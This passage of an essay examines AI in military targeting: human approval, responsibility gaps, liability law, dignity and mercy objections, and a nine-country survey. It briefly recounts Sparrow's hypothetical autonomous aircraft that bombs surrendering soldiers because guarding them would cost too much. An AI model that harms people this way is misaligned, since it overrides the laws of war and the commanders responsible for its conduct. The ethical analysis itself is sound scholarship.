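Semafor also quotes a British defence official who told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That may be true, but it doesn't follow that waiting for human approval would make Britain lose a battle. Saving a few seconds could decide whether a ship survives a drone swarm, but would have made no difference to an attack on a building in Minab that had been on file for years. Everyone else still has a duty to protect civilians, even if an enemy disregards them. A faster system can also hit the wrong target sooner. A senior American special operations officer, also quoted by Semafor, said that troops must be careful that AI delivers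 violence only where they intend it.

The two sides agree more than their argument about final human approval suggests. Wesley and Poynton want the strictest requirements for direct human review in populated areas and wherever a system selects people as targets, and they would allow more autonomy against military equipment in a bounded area. They also want commanders to be able to supervise and end an operation. The two sides still disagree mostly about who decides that an area is empty enough, and on what evidence.

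### Finding out whether an approval was real

An army can record how long each officer spent on a target, which sources the officer opened and how many recommendations the officer refused. These records help to show whether requiring the officers' approval changes anything. A low refusal rate proves little if the machine is usually right, so investigators have to compare the records with what was at the target.

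Feldstein asked at the hearing to what extent the Pentagon was "collecting data and verifying the target accuracy" of its thousands of strikes. He wanted it to review operations afterwards to see whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military had limited ability to tell whether AI was contributing to wrongful strikes on civilians. She proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI played a part in each incident, which the law does not specifically require.

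Such reviews need staff and data. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the department had lost or reassigned people who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for managing the data. Chapa said it may also be hard to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said the public had often learned about military AI from journalists and whistleblowers instead of the government.

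Within a year of the bill's passage, the Pentagon would have to report to Congress on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. As drafted, the bill would not require the report to separate lawful attacks that the procedures delayed from mistaken ones that they stopped, so Congress could learn how much the procedures had hindered the use of force without learning how many people they had saved. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the annual defence policy bill as the most likely route for such measures.

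## Who is responsible when a delegated decision goes wrong

Investigators know whom to question first when a soldier picks a target and fires, but when software has ranked or chosen the target, the programmers can say that they never picked it, and the commander can say that the machine got it wrong. Such cases may create a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone should answer although no one meets the usual conditions for blame. Philosophers disagree about whether machines create these gaps, and military lawyers must handle the same cases under rules that states wrote with human decisions in mind.

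### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is therefore to blame, but the maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

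A machine that keeps learning while in use disrupts this arrangement, because nobody can write an accurate manual for it. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that remembers which ground was easy to cross, and later drives into a hole because of something it learned on Mars. The operator never steered it there, and the programmer had implemented a sensible method correctly. A better programmer could not have removed all such errors, since the rover learns by trial and error.

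Matthias thought society could not do without these machines and would have to find some way of dealing with the gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a different conclusion about weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not mistaken them for anything else, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

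1. An army may use a weapon only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control.
3. The programmers could not foresee what the weapon would choose to attack.
4. The commander who launched it did not control that choice.
5. Nobody can punish a machine, so the machine can't be responsible either.
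6. There is no better candidate.

Therefore armies may not use such weapons.

This claim is about autonomous weapons in principle. Robillard (2017) disputes it in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* and distinguishes it from contingent worries such as proliferation or abuse by states.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about programmers confuses predicting a particular error with foreseeing a risk of errors. Developers who trained a model on desert images can't say which lorry it will mistake for a launcher in the snow, but they can foresee that it will make more mistakes there. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for risks without knowing the exact outcome. Suppose one launch in 100 hits the wrong target and a commander orders 200 launches. If the errors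 are independent, the chance of hitting at least one wrong target is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99^200). The commander doesn't know which launch will go wrong, but can foresee that at least one probably will.

Sparrow accepts much of this. He says that if a weapon's autonomy only means that it is somewhat unpredictable, the commander is like an artillery officer who knows that some shells will land off target. He thinks the comparison fails once machines really choose their own targets, because the commander's orders then influence the choice without determining it. He admits that the meaning of "really choosing" remains somewhat mysterious, and he wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still like other long-range weapons. His premise about commanders is therefore strongest for machines with goals of their own. If the Ukrainian account of its code is right, however, the drone that hit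 Zaporizhzhia was looking for kinds of object that a person had specified.

Sparrow also compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to bear the blame. The comparison can also be used against his argument, because we blame the adults who send children to fight. In 2012, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of using child soldiers. Wood objects that the comparison makes military AI seem more unpredictable than any lawful weapon could be. Combatants must be able to control a weapon's effects, so a commander who uses a highly unpredictable one has already done wrong by launching it. If the weapon is predictable enough to be lawful, the commander has much of the control that Sparrow says is missing.

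There are still rare cases in which nobody is at fault for a death, because a careful commander launched a well-tested weapon and it made a freak error.

The premise that machines can't be punished is the most secure. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the worry behind it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. An army can delete or retrain a bad model, but this is closer to repair than to punishment. For Sparrow, a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that would oblige us to compensate it if we punished it by mistake. Building such a machine wouldn't help, because armies want robots so that they don't have to risk soldiers' lives, and this robot's life would matter as a soldier's does.

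Sparrow argues that someone must answer for deaths in war because killing people without accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, because their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and for what reasons, and because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. These reasons support different demands, since a defence ministry can explain a death to the family, pay compensation and change its procedures even if no individual deserves punishment. Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, so a few freak errors would not rule a weapon out.

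Some people would tolerate an even larger responsibility gap if fewer people died. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians and machines would kill 60. An army that kept the soldiers so that there was always someone to blame would cause 40 extra deaths, and it is hard to see how it could justify that to the victims. But an army that faces no consequences for its machines' errors has less reason to reduce them, and may attack more often. If it carried out 2,000 attacks because the machines made attacking easy, it would wrongly kill 120 civilians. The case for tolerating a gap is therefore stronger when outsiders can check the numbers and somebody still owes the victims an explanation and compensation.

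### Accepting the blame in advance

If the responsibility gap arises because it would be unfair to blame the commander, someone else could volunteer to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. This person could become a scapegoat, blamed for deaths they are connected to only through their job title.

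The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argue that blame is fair only if a person's intentions and actions are connected with the outcome and the person understood what might follow. An unpredictable weapon makes both conditions harder to meet. They therefore suggest that the people who design, develop or deploy it make a *moral gambit*, which means going ahead knowing that it may do something nobody intended, hoping that it won't, and agreeing to take the blame if it does. Nobody may order them to accept this responsibility, and it can't come with a rank. Their institutions must give them the information they need to judge the risk, including how the model works and how it was developed.

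Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for weapons meant to disable equipment or to incapacitate people without killing or permanently injuring them. With lethal weapons, they argue, the person taking the gambit risks other people's lives. Civilians never agreed to that risk, and even soldiers, who accept that the enemy may kill them, can expect the enemy to do it on purpose. But artillery officers also put other people's lives at risk, and few people think artillery is forbidden for that reason. The restriction therefore makes sense only if uncertainty about whom a weapon will select is morally worse than uncertainty about where a shell will land. If a well-tested weapon picked the wrong target less often than shells went astray, I doubt that this difference could justify banning the weapon and allowing artillery.

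Volunteering also has no effect if nobody enforces the promise. After the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, two senior commanders reviewed the case and recommended no punishment for anyone, and the defence secretary agreed. If officers expected the same leniency after accepting a gambit, they would have little reason to be careful. Officers who expected harsh punishment might instead refuse to use a weapon that would have saved lives.

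### Sharing the responsibility, and tracing it

Groups, as well as individuals, can be responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the options and get evidence about them, and controls which one it takes. A defence ministry plausibly meets these conditions, since it can commission tests, read the results and cancel a weapon. A loose network of data labellers, chip makers and software firms probably does not, because many of its members don't know what the network as a whole is doing.

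Taddeo and Blanchard think that blaming a group is unfair to members who never shared its intentions. They also cite the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that men, not abstract entities, commit international crimes. That is a good reason to keep looking for guilty individuals, but it doesn't excuse the institution. If 20 people each make a small, forgivable omission and a school ends up on a target list, the institution may be more at fault than any of them for organizing their work so badly, and only the institution can reorganize it.

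Wood (2024) doubts that the responsibility gap is common, arguing that in almost all cases one or more people are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deciding to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2025) adds that people who use a system to extend their own will can keep both control and responsibility. Wood's proposal that users act as handlers is meant to make responsibility even clearer.

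I think this is right about who should answer first, but "everything that follows" is too broad. If a company hid a defect, the commander who launched its weapon in good faith should not bear the company's share of the responsibility. Perhaps only people with access to secret records, such as those showing who approved the Minab strike, can trace the line.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that, instead of leaving a gap in responsibility, people will blame the nearest human for a failure that person had little power to prevent. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

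In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking away from the road, so she was partly to blame, but she was the last safeguard in a system that others had designed badly.

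Sparrow considers a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. He asks whether we can still blame the pilot for firing if the icon is wrong. The pilot made the final decision, but based it on one the software had already made. A targeting officer who has 86 seconds for each target and sees only the software's label is hardly better placed. Keeping a human in the loop formally closes the responsibility gap, but it can do so by giving the army someone to blame. It would be fairer to blame approvers only for mistakes they had the means to catch.

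### State responsibility

Legal and moral responsibility do not always coincide. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that the two may diverge when armed forces use AI in value judgements. Even so, a state can be legally responsible for a strike when no person has committed a crime.

Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct attributable to it that breaches one of its obligations. Its armed forces are part of the state, so what they do counts as its conduct even if they exceed their orders or use software. A claimant doesn't need to identify a guilty officer, or to prove intent unless the particular rule requires it. A responsible state owes full reparation, but the victims may have no court in which to claim it.

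Crootof points out a loophole that leaves the victims of a true accident with no legal remedy. A person commits a war crime only by acting wilfully, and a state is responsible only if it did something internationally wrongful. She thinks both standards are appropriate but wants a separate system to compensate civilians, which would also give armed forces a reason to avoid accidents.

The loophole may be narrower than it looks. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, failing to take all reasonable steps to verify a target is a separate violation of the law from hitting a civilian building. On that view, the United States could be responsible for the strike even if everyone involved believed the school was a naval building.

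### Crimes and honest mistakes

Individuals face punishment only if they had a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by stale records falls well short of intent if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school, and that even gross negligence would not be enough. The United States has not joined the court, and its own war crimes law excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

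Other courts have required less than knowledge. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. Under that standard, it could be a war crime if an officer sees a note that a depot may now be a clinic, thinks it could well be true, and orders the strike without checking. This would be harder to prosecute under the International Criminal Court's statute, because the officer suspected that the building was a clinic but did not know it. An officer who never saw the note but should have asked for it was negligent, which is not enough for this crime under either standard. The UN mission's finding that the Minab strike "went beyond negligence" suggests recklessness, which may help explain why the mission saw grounds for a war crime and Just Security did not.

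An honest mistake of fact can be a defence. After the Second World War, an American tribunal in Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for destroying towns in northern Norway as he retreated from Soviet troops. The troops turned out not to be close behind him, but the judges acquitted him on that charge because the destruction could have seemed militarily necessary given what he knew at the time.

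Whether a mistake has to be reasonable depends on the rule. For a crime that requires intent, even a careless mistake can defeat the charge, because the person did not mean to attack civilians. To decide whether the attack itself was lawful, the United States applies a stricter test, which requires the attacker's belief to be reasonable and held in good faith. According to Just Security, without this American qualification, attacking a civilian object violates the principle of distinction whatever the attacker believed. A careless officer might therefore escape a war crimes charge and still have carried out an unlawful attack.

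*Command responsibility* makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Just Security says that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the international court's statute applies the second part of that test to civilian superiors. Military commanders are liable if they *should have known*, which is easier to prove. The doctrine still probably wouldn't apply to a mistaken strike, because it requires a crime by subordinates, and neither a mistaken analyst nor a machine has committed one. Anyone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians would be guilty as the attacker, whether or not the law treats the weapon as a subordinate. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to existing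 legal doctrines for people who direct others towards bad ends.

Just Security considers the American military offence of dereliction of duty more promising for prosecuting carelessness. Prosecutors must show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They don't have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. But the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst or a software engineer.

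### When it is reasonable to rely on a recommendation

Relying on a good record is reasonable only if the record is for the same task in similar conditions, the person has no specific reason for doubt, and they have made whatever checks they feasibly could. What is feasible depends on the time and people available, so planners preparing to hit a fixed building have much less excuse for skipping checks than a crew under missile attack. At five minutes per site, ten people could look up 1,000 sites on a public map in just over eight hours.

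A commander can't personally reinspect every target and may reasonably rely on staff who have done so. Just Security stresses that American doctrine requires targeting officers to use current intelligence from all sources instead of accepting a database's classification. Military lawyers and the approving commander share this duty. A commander who knows that the staff skipped the check, or who has received a general warning about outdated records, can no longer reasonably treat the classification as verified. The duty continues after the first missile hits. Just Security calls on investigators to establish whether anyone reassessed the Minab target before the second and third missiles hit, or whether the military had programmed all three in advance.

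The *custodian of a database* often knows better than the commander how old the records are. Custodians can't be expected to revisit every building, but they can date each entry, pass on corrections and tell users which records nobody has checked lately. They would be at fault if they knew planners were using old entries to select targets and gave no warning. The analyst who noted changes at the Minab site in 2019 seems to have done part of this job. Punishing that analyst because the note went no further would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

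Sparrow thinks vendors can pass responsibility to the buyer by disclosing what their weapons can't do. That seems fair only if the warning reaches the people who will depend on the weapons. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected more of Maven than the contract promised. A vendor that learned its users had such expectations would have a moral duty to correct them.

Legal pressure on vendors is weak. Crootof writes that military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors from design-defect claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition gives a company a reason to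 disclose defects, but the company could meet it by telling a procurement office without telling any targeting officers.

A ministry decides how many analysts check targets, whether reviews are compulsory and which systems may enter service. *Meaningful Human Command* argues that autonomous weapons require a legal review before use, and that states should be able to show an adequate connection between each weapon and a human operator. Just Security adds that states must investigate credible allegations of serious violations.

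The ministry is best placed to foresee harm, because it can estimate how many of its target records are wrong without knowing which ones. Criminal liability requires that someone knew a particular building's record was wrong, so nobody may be liable, even though the people who decided not to pay for checks on the records could have predicted roughly how many mistakes there would be.

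## Whether some decisions should stay with humans however well machines perform

Some critics think it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, even if it never chose the wrong person. A defence ministry would not satisfy them by correcting its records, testing its software in every kind of terrain and paying for every check until its machines made fewer mistakes than its soldiers, because they object to a machine making the decision at all.

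### The case that machines could fight more lawfully

The best-known argument for delegation comes from the roboticist Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He expects machines to behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and he cites a 2006 report by the US Army's surgeon general on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

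A machine does not get angry or want to avenge a friend. Arkin adds that it could combine information from more sensors and need not distort new information to fit prior expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. It could also record and report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Above all, it has no life to protect, so it can wait when the situation is unclear.

Imagine that 1,000 cars fail to slow down at a checkpoint over a year, and that ten of them carry bombs. Soldiers who fired at every car would shoot at 990 harmless ones. If machines guarded the checkpoint alone, they could wait for each car to stop or explode, and the army would lose ten machines.

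But this advantage comes from removing the soldier from the checkpoint, which a remotely controlled machine would also do. Its operator, miles away, would have no need to shoot in self-defence. The argument for autonomy in particular has to rest on steadiness, speed and the machine's ability to work when the enemy cuts its communications link.

French replies that Arkin compares real soldiers with imagined robots, which makes his claim hard to test. She says violations are the exception in disciplined units and that better training and leadership could reduce them further. Her reply is fair, although 10 per cent is a large share of people to admit to violations.

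A more serious difficulty is that people other than frightened or angry soldiers are also responsible for atrocities. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes revenge and recklessness, but also genocide, collective punishment and the belief that killing civilians will help to win. He says that such thinking is alien to AI, which may be true, but a government that wanted to punish a town could make its inhabitants the target profile. The machines would then carry out the massacre without hesitating, whereas soldiers sometimes refuse. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and villagers and got some of the villagers out. Armed forces could give machines the right to refuse orders too, but Arkin acknowledges that they may be reluctant to do so.

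### When using the better weapon becomes a duty

The legal duty to take precautions in attack also covers the choice of weapon. If an army owned machines that harmed fewer civilians than its soldiers, it would have to justify sending the soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin points out that Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, has argued for a moral duty to use precision-guided munitions in cities. He thinks the same reasoning could one day apply to robots, though "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow, well-defined situations. He had tested his own prototype only in simulation, and he supported a moratorium until such weapons met international standards.

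*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) sets a lower standard. It argues that states must use autonomous weapons once the weapons obey the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system does, because fewer young people would then suffer the trauma and guilt of killing. At equal performance, however, civilians gain nothing, and all the benefit goes to the side that owns the weapons.

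Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, are also mainly concerned with who gains and who loses. Most defenders of autonomous weapons have argued that they would save lives overall. In just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, the total number of lives saved doesn't settle whether using a weapon is justified, so Simpson and Müller look for a defence that doesn't depend on it. They borrow from engineering the idea of a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability a system must reach given its value, the cost of making it, the harm it does when it fails and who bears that harm. If a bridge meets a sensible standard and collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

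A single failure can't show whether some products meet the standard. Suppose regulators accept that one patient in 1,000 will hallucinate after taking a malaria drug. To judge whether the drug meets that standard, they need figures for everyone who took it, not just one patient who hallucinated. On this view, neither one wrongful death nor one clean mission would show whether a weapon was acceptable.

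Simpson and Müller conclude that autonomous weapons are permissible if they redistribute risk fairly, and that some will do so. Distributing risk fairly can differ from saving the most lives. For example, a hypothetical attack would kill 20 soldiers and ten civilians if soldiers carried it out, but no soldiers and 15 civilians if machines did. Using machines would halve the total deaths, but five more civilians would die to keep 20 soldiers safe. If the machines killed eight civilians instead, using them would be much easier to defend, because both soldiers and civilians would be safer.

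The comparison with bridges and drugs is imperfect because drivers and patients benefit from the product that endangers them. Civilians in an enemy town benefit from a safer weapon only if the attack would have happened anyway. If machines make a government more willing to attack, those civilians face a risk they would not otherwise face.

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that one plausible exception would refute some opponents' claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law of war, since that claim covers every possible design and environment. A weapon that attacks only warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea is a good candidate. Objections in principle therefore matter most for weapons that select people as targets.

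### Dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that machines lack morality and mortality, and should therefore not have the power of life and death over humans. Peter Asaro argues that killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether it is justified in the particular case, and compares this requirement to the right to due process. The ICRC also holds that the process behind a death matters as well as the result, and it wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

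This objection is difficult to apply to civilians. Suppose people in a town could choose between soldiers who would wrongly kill ten of them and machines that would wrongly kill five. Most would presumably choose the machines, and it would be odd to overrule them out of respect for their dignity. A defender of dignity can reply that people accept humiliating treatment when the alternative is worse, and that the treatment is still humiliating. That seems right, but it means that dignity has to be weighed against the five lives the machines would save.

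The objection is stronger for enemy soldiers. They are lawful targets, so greater accuracy doesn't protect them, except where a machine can wait before firing and give them more time to surrender.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016), one of the best-known opponents of autonomous weapons, looks for a firmer basis in just war theory. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that even the violence of war must be directed at its victims as people, for reasons that have to do with them. Sparrow concedes that the foundations for calling these weapons evil in themselves are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but concludes that they are strong enough to support a prohibition. He also concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is quite good in some restricted settings.

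### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer two objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). One is that nobody can write down good moral judgement as a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules can't have it. This objection depends on how the machine works and what it can do. Modern systems learn mostly from examples, and if one of them behaved as well as a good soldier in situations it had never met, it would be hard to see what it lacked in practice.

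Purves and colleagues' other objection applies even to a machine that always does the right thing. They describe a soldier who joins the army because he hates the enemy's race but kills only lawful targets, and a sociopath who follows every rule but isn't moved by moral reasons. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man to war. A machine can't act for moral reasons at all, so they think sending one is like sending the sociopath. The example also weakens the argument about sparing soldiers guilt, because few people would want an army to recruit a sociopath on the grounds that he would feel none.

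An artillery shell has no moral reasons either, but people don't object to it on that ground because the gunner has them. The commander who launches an autonomous weapon has reasons too, but Purves and colleagues see a difference because the weapon chooses whom to kill. They accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, which makes no choice. They agree that such a mine would still be better in another respect, because it could spare the children.

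They think the lack of moral reasons always counts against using such a weapon, but a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. They therefore don't propose an absolute ban.

### Mercy

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had in his sights an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because the trousers made him stop seeing the man as simply a fascist.

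The man was a lawful target, so a test of lawful targeting would have counted Orwell's decision not to shoot as an error. A machine could score perfectly on that test without ever showing mercy. In Colonel Campbell's case in Somalia, a machine with better sensors might have detected the children in the tanks, but Orwell already had all the facts he needed to shoot.

Some critics think that only someone who can recognise another human being should decide to kill one. Software is good at detecting people in images, but these critics mean something more, as when Orwell recognised someone whose embarrassment he could imagine. Heyns's remark about mortality similarly suggests that whoever takes a life should understand what it is to lose one.

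Designers could program some restraint into a weapon, such as a rule against firing at people who are undressed, asleep or carrying the wounded. The machine might then spare more people than soldiers do, and spare them more evenly, since soldiers' mercy depends on their mood and may favour people who look like them. A critic could answer that this is no longer mercy, because someone decided it in advance for everybody. Even if so, the person spared still survives. However, the rule cannot cover unusual details that nobody thought to list.

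### One death by four weapons

An enemy sentry stands alone at an ammunition depot at night. He is a lawful target, and nobody else is close enough to be harmed. The table compares four ways he might die. The landmine in the table belongs to a state that has not joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

| What kills the sentry | Did a person decide to kill him in particular? | Who had a reason for the attack? | Could anyone have spared him? |
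|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier with a rifle | Yes | The soldier, whether the reason was good or bad | Yes, until the soldier fired |
| A shell aimed at the depot | No, an officer chose the depot | The officer | Only if an observer saw him in time |
| A landmine | No, someone chose where to lay it | The person who laid it | No |
| An autonomous weapon | No, a commander chose the area and the target profile | The commander | Only if someone was watching and could stop it |

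An artillery shell has more in common with an autonomous weapon than with a rifle. Few people think that dignity forbids artillery, so critics must either condemn much of modern warfare or identify something else wrong with autonomous weapons. Biggar, a theologian, asks how soldiers can keep the virtues of fortitude and chivalry while using lethal weapons from a safe distance. His question is a good one, but it applies equally to artillery crews and drone pilots.

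The most plausible difference between an autonomous weapon and a shell is that the weapon sorts people. The shell kills whoever is at the depot, whereas the weapon measures the sentry's shape, warmth and movement and attacks him because he matches a description. Critics find it degrading to turn a person's features into conditions for his death. But sorting would also save a cook who had brought the sentry his dinner. If the army would otherwise shell the depot, the autonomous weapon could be the more humane choice. If it would otherwise send a soldier who could take the sentry prisoner, replacing the soldier removes that possibility, a loss that accuracy figures don't measure. The comparison supports keeping the decision with a human wherever someone can really see the person, but it doesn't show that using an autonomous weapon is always worse than shelling.

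### People as data points

The objections in principle can still apply in practice to a decision-support system, even though a person decides to attack. An officer who spends seconds on a name chosen by its score has hardly considered the man behind it, and can't show him mercy if the score is all the officer sees. The officer has a reason for approving the attack, but can only repeat the score if asked what the man did.

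Elke Schwarz, whom French quotes, describes a "moral vacuum" that arises when a technical process has already determined that a killing is permissible. Her example is a signature strike, in which an algorithm analyzes people's pattern of life to assess whether they behave like terrorists.

Intelligence files reduced people to data long before armed forces used AI. When an AI system scores a person, it matters whether the officer can see the facts about that person behind the score. Suppose a man has a high score because he often phones a known militant. If the system shows that the militant is his brother, the officer can consider whether the calls are evidence of anything. If it shows only the score, the man gets no more individual attention than he would from an autonomous weapon.

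### The gradual loss of moral skill

People learn moral judgement partly by exercising it. If software decides the easy cases, officers get less practice and may be unprepared for the difficult ones it passes to them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom French also quotes, argues that military robots that let a privileged minority detach itself further from the horrors of war are inconsistent with virtues such as courage, justice and empathy.

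This problem, unlike errors in recognition, could grow as machines improve, because a better machine leaves people with less to do. There is little direct evidence about moral skill, but there is some about reasoning in general. In a study of flight planning that French cites, 40 per cent of pilots who received an automated solution reasoned less, or not at all, when the problem was uncertain, even though they had tools for exploring the alternatives. She also reports that senior medical professionals were much likelier to trust their own judgement over an AI system's advice, while less experienced doctors tended to defer. If the senior staff became confident through years of deciding without a machine, a service that adopts the machine everywhere may stop producing such people.

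That is a reason to train officers on difficult cases without software, rather than to keep using a worse system, because an army could not justify extra civilian deaths as a way to give its officers practice.

### Choosing whom to treat

French discusses software that would help combat medics choose which casualties to treat first. It might spare them *moral injury*, the damage people suffer when they lose confidence that they or others will act rightly. A medic who obeys an order to leave a casualty may feel they have failed as a carer, even though they acted properly as a soldier. French and Sara Gaines, whose work she draws on, doubt that software would help much, because a medic who didn't fully agree with the machine could still feel guilty for not overruling it.

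Triage complicates the argument about data points, because reducing people to numbers isn't always disrespectful. Hospitals already use scores to decide who needs treatment first. A score can protect patients from a doctor who favours friends or officers, and few patients would feel degraded by a rule that applied to everyone. But a triage score serves the patients as a group, including those who have to wait, while a targeting score does not serve the people it rates.

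This makes delegation easier to defend in triage than in targeting. But a casualty may ask a medic to treat the man beside him first, and a triage score has no way to include that request.

### Deciding whether to go to war

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, examine AI in decisions to resort to force. They distinguish three kinds of work: low-level work such as finding vehicles in an image, finding patterns in enemy movements, and the high-level work of proposing scenarios and courses of action to political leaders. They are concerned about the high-level work, mainly because nobody can find out afterwards whether the advice was good, rather than on grounds of dignity.

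They compare it with code-making, where failure eventually becomes visible. In 1943 Japanese forces sent Admiral Yamamoto's travel plans in a code the Americans could read, and American aircraft shot him down. If software interprets an enemy's troop movements as preparation for an invasion, a government may attack first. If the enemy then never invades, the government may believe that its attack prevented the invasion, although none may have been coming.

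Müller and colleagues add that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy. A state that faced one such decision every five years would need 500 years to collect 100 cases, and most of them would come from conditions that no longer applied. With target recognition, an army can compare a machine's performance with its soldiers'. Decisions on war have no comparable record, so the condition "however well machines perform" has no clear meaning for them.

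Leaders' own judgement is equally hard to verify and has often been poor. Software could still help them by searching for evidence against the case for war. But someone also has to decide what is worth fighting for and how many deaths to accept. Citizens can vote out a government that decides badly, but not a model, and a leader who claimed only to have followed a model's advice would be avoiding responsibility for a decision that voters should be able to judge.

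### What people in nine countries think

Opponents of autonomous weapons often appeal to a widespread moral aversion to them. *Beyond Killer Robots* tests how strong this aversion is. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It used quotas to match each sample to the country's internet users by age, gender and region. Fieldwork ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so most people probably answered before the war with Iran began.

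Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal and three lethal, and each set of three ran from decision support to full autonomy. These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse satellite images to find supply routes | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
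| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Identify targets for future air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

In all nine countries, people preferred the non-lethal uses on average, and they liked the fully autonomous lethal system least. In Germany, the step to full autonomy lowered the rating by 0.65 points for lethal uses and by only 0.19 for non-lethal ones. Even so, the average for the autonomous lethal system fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

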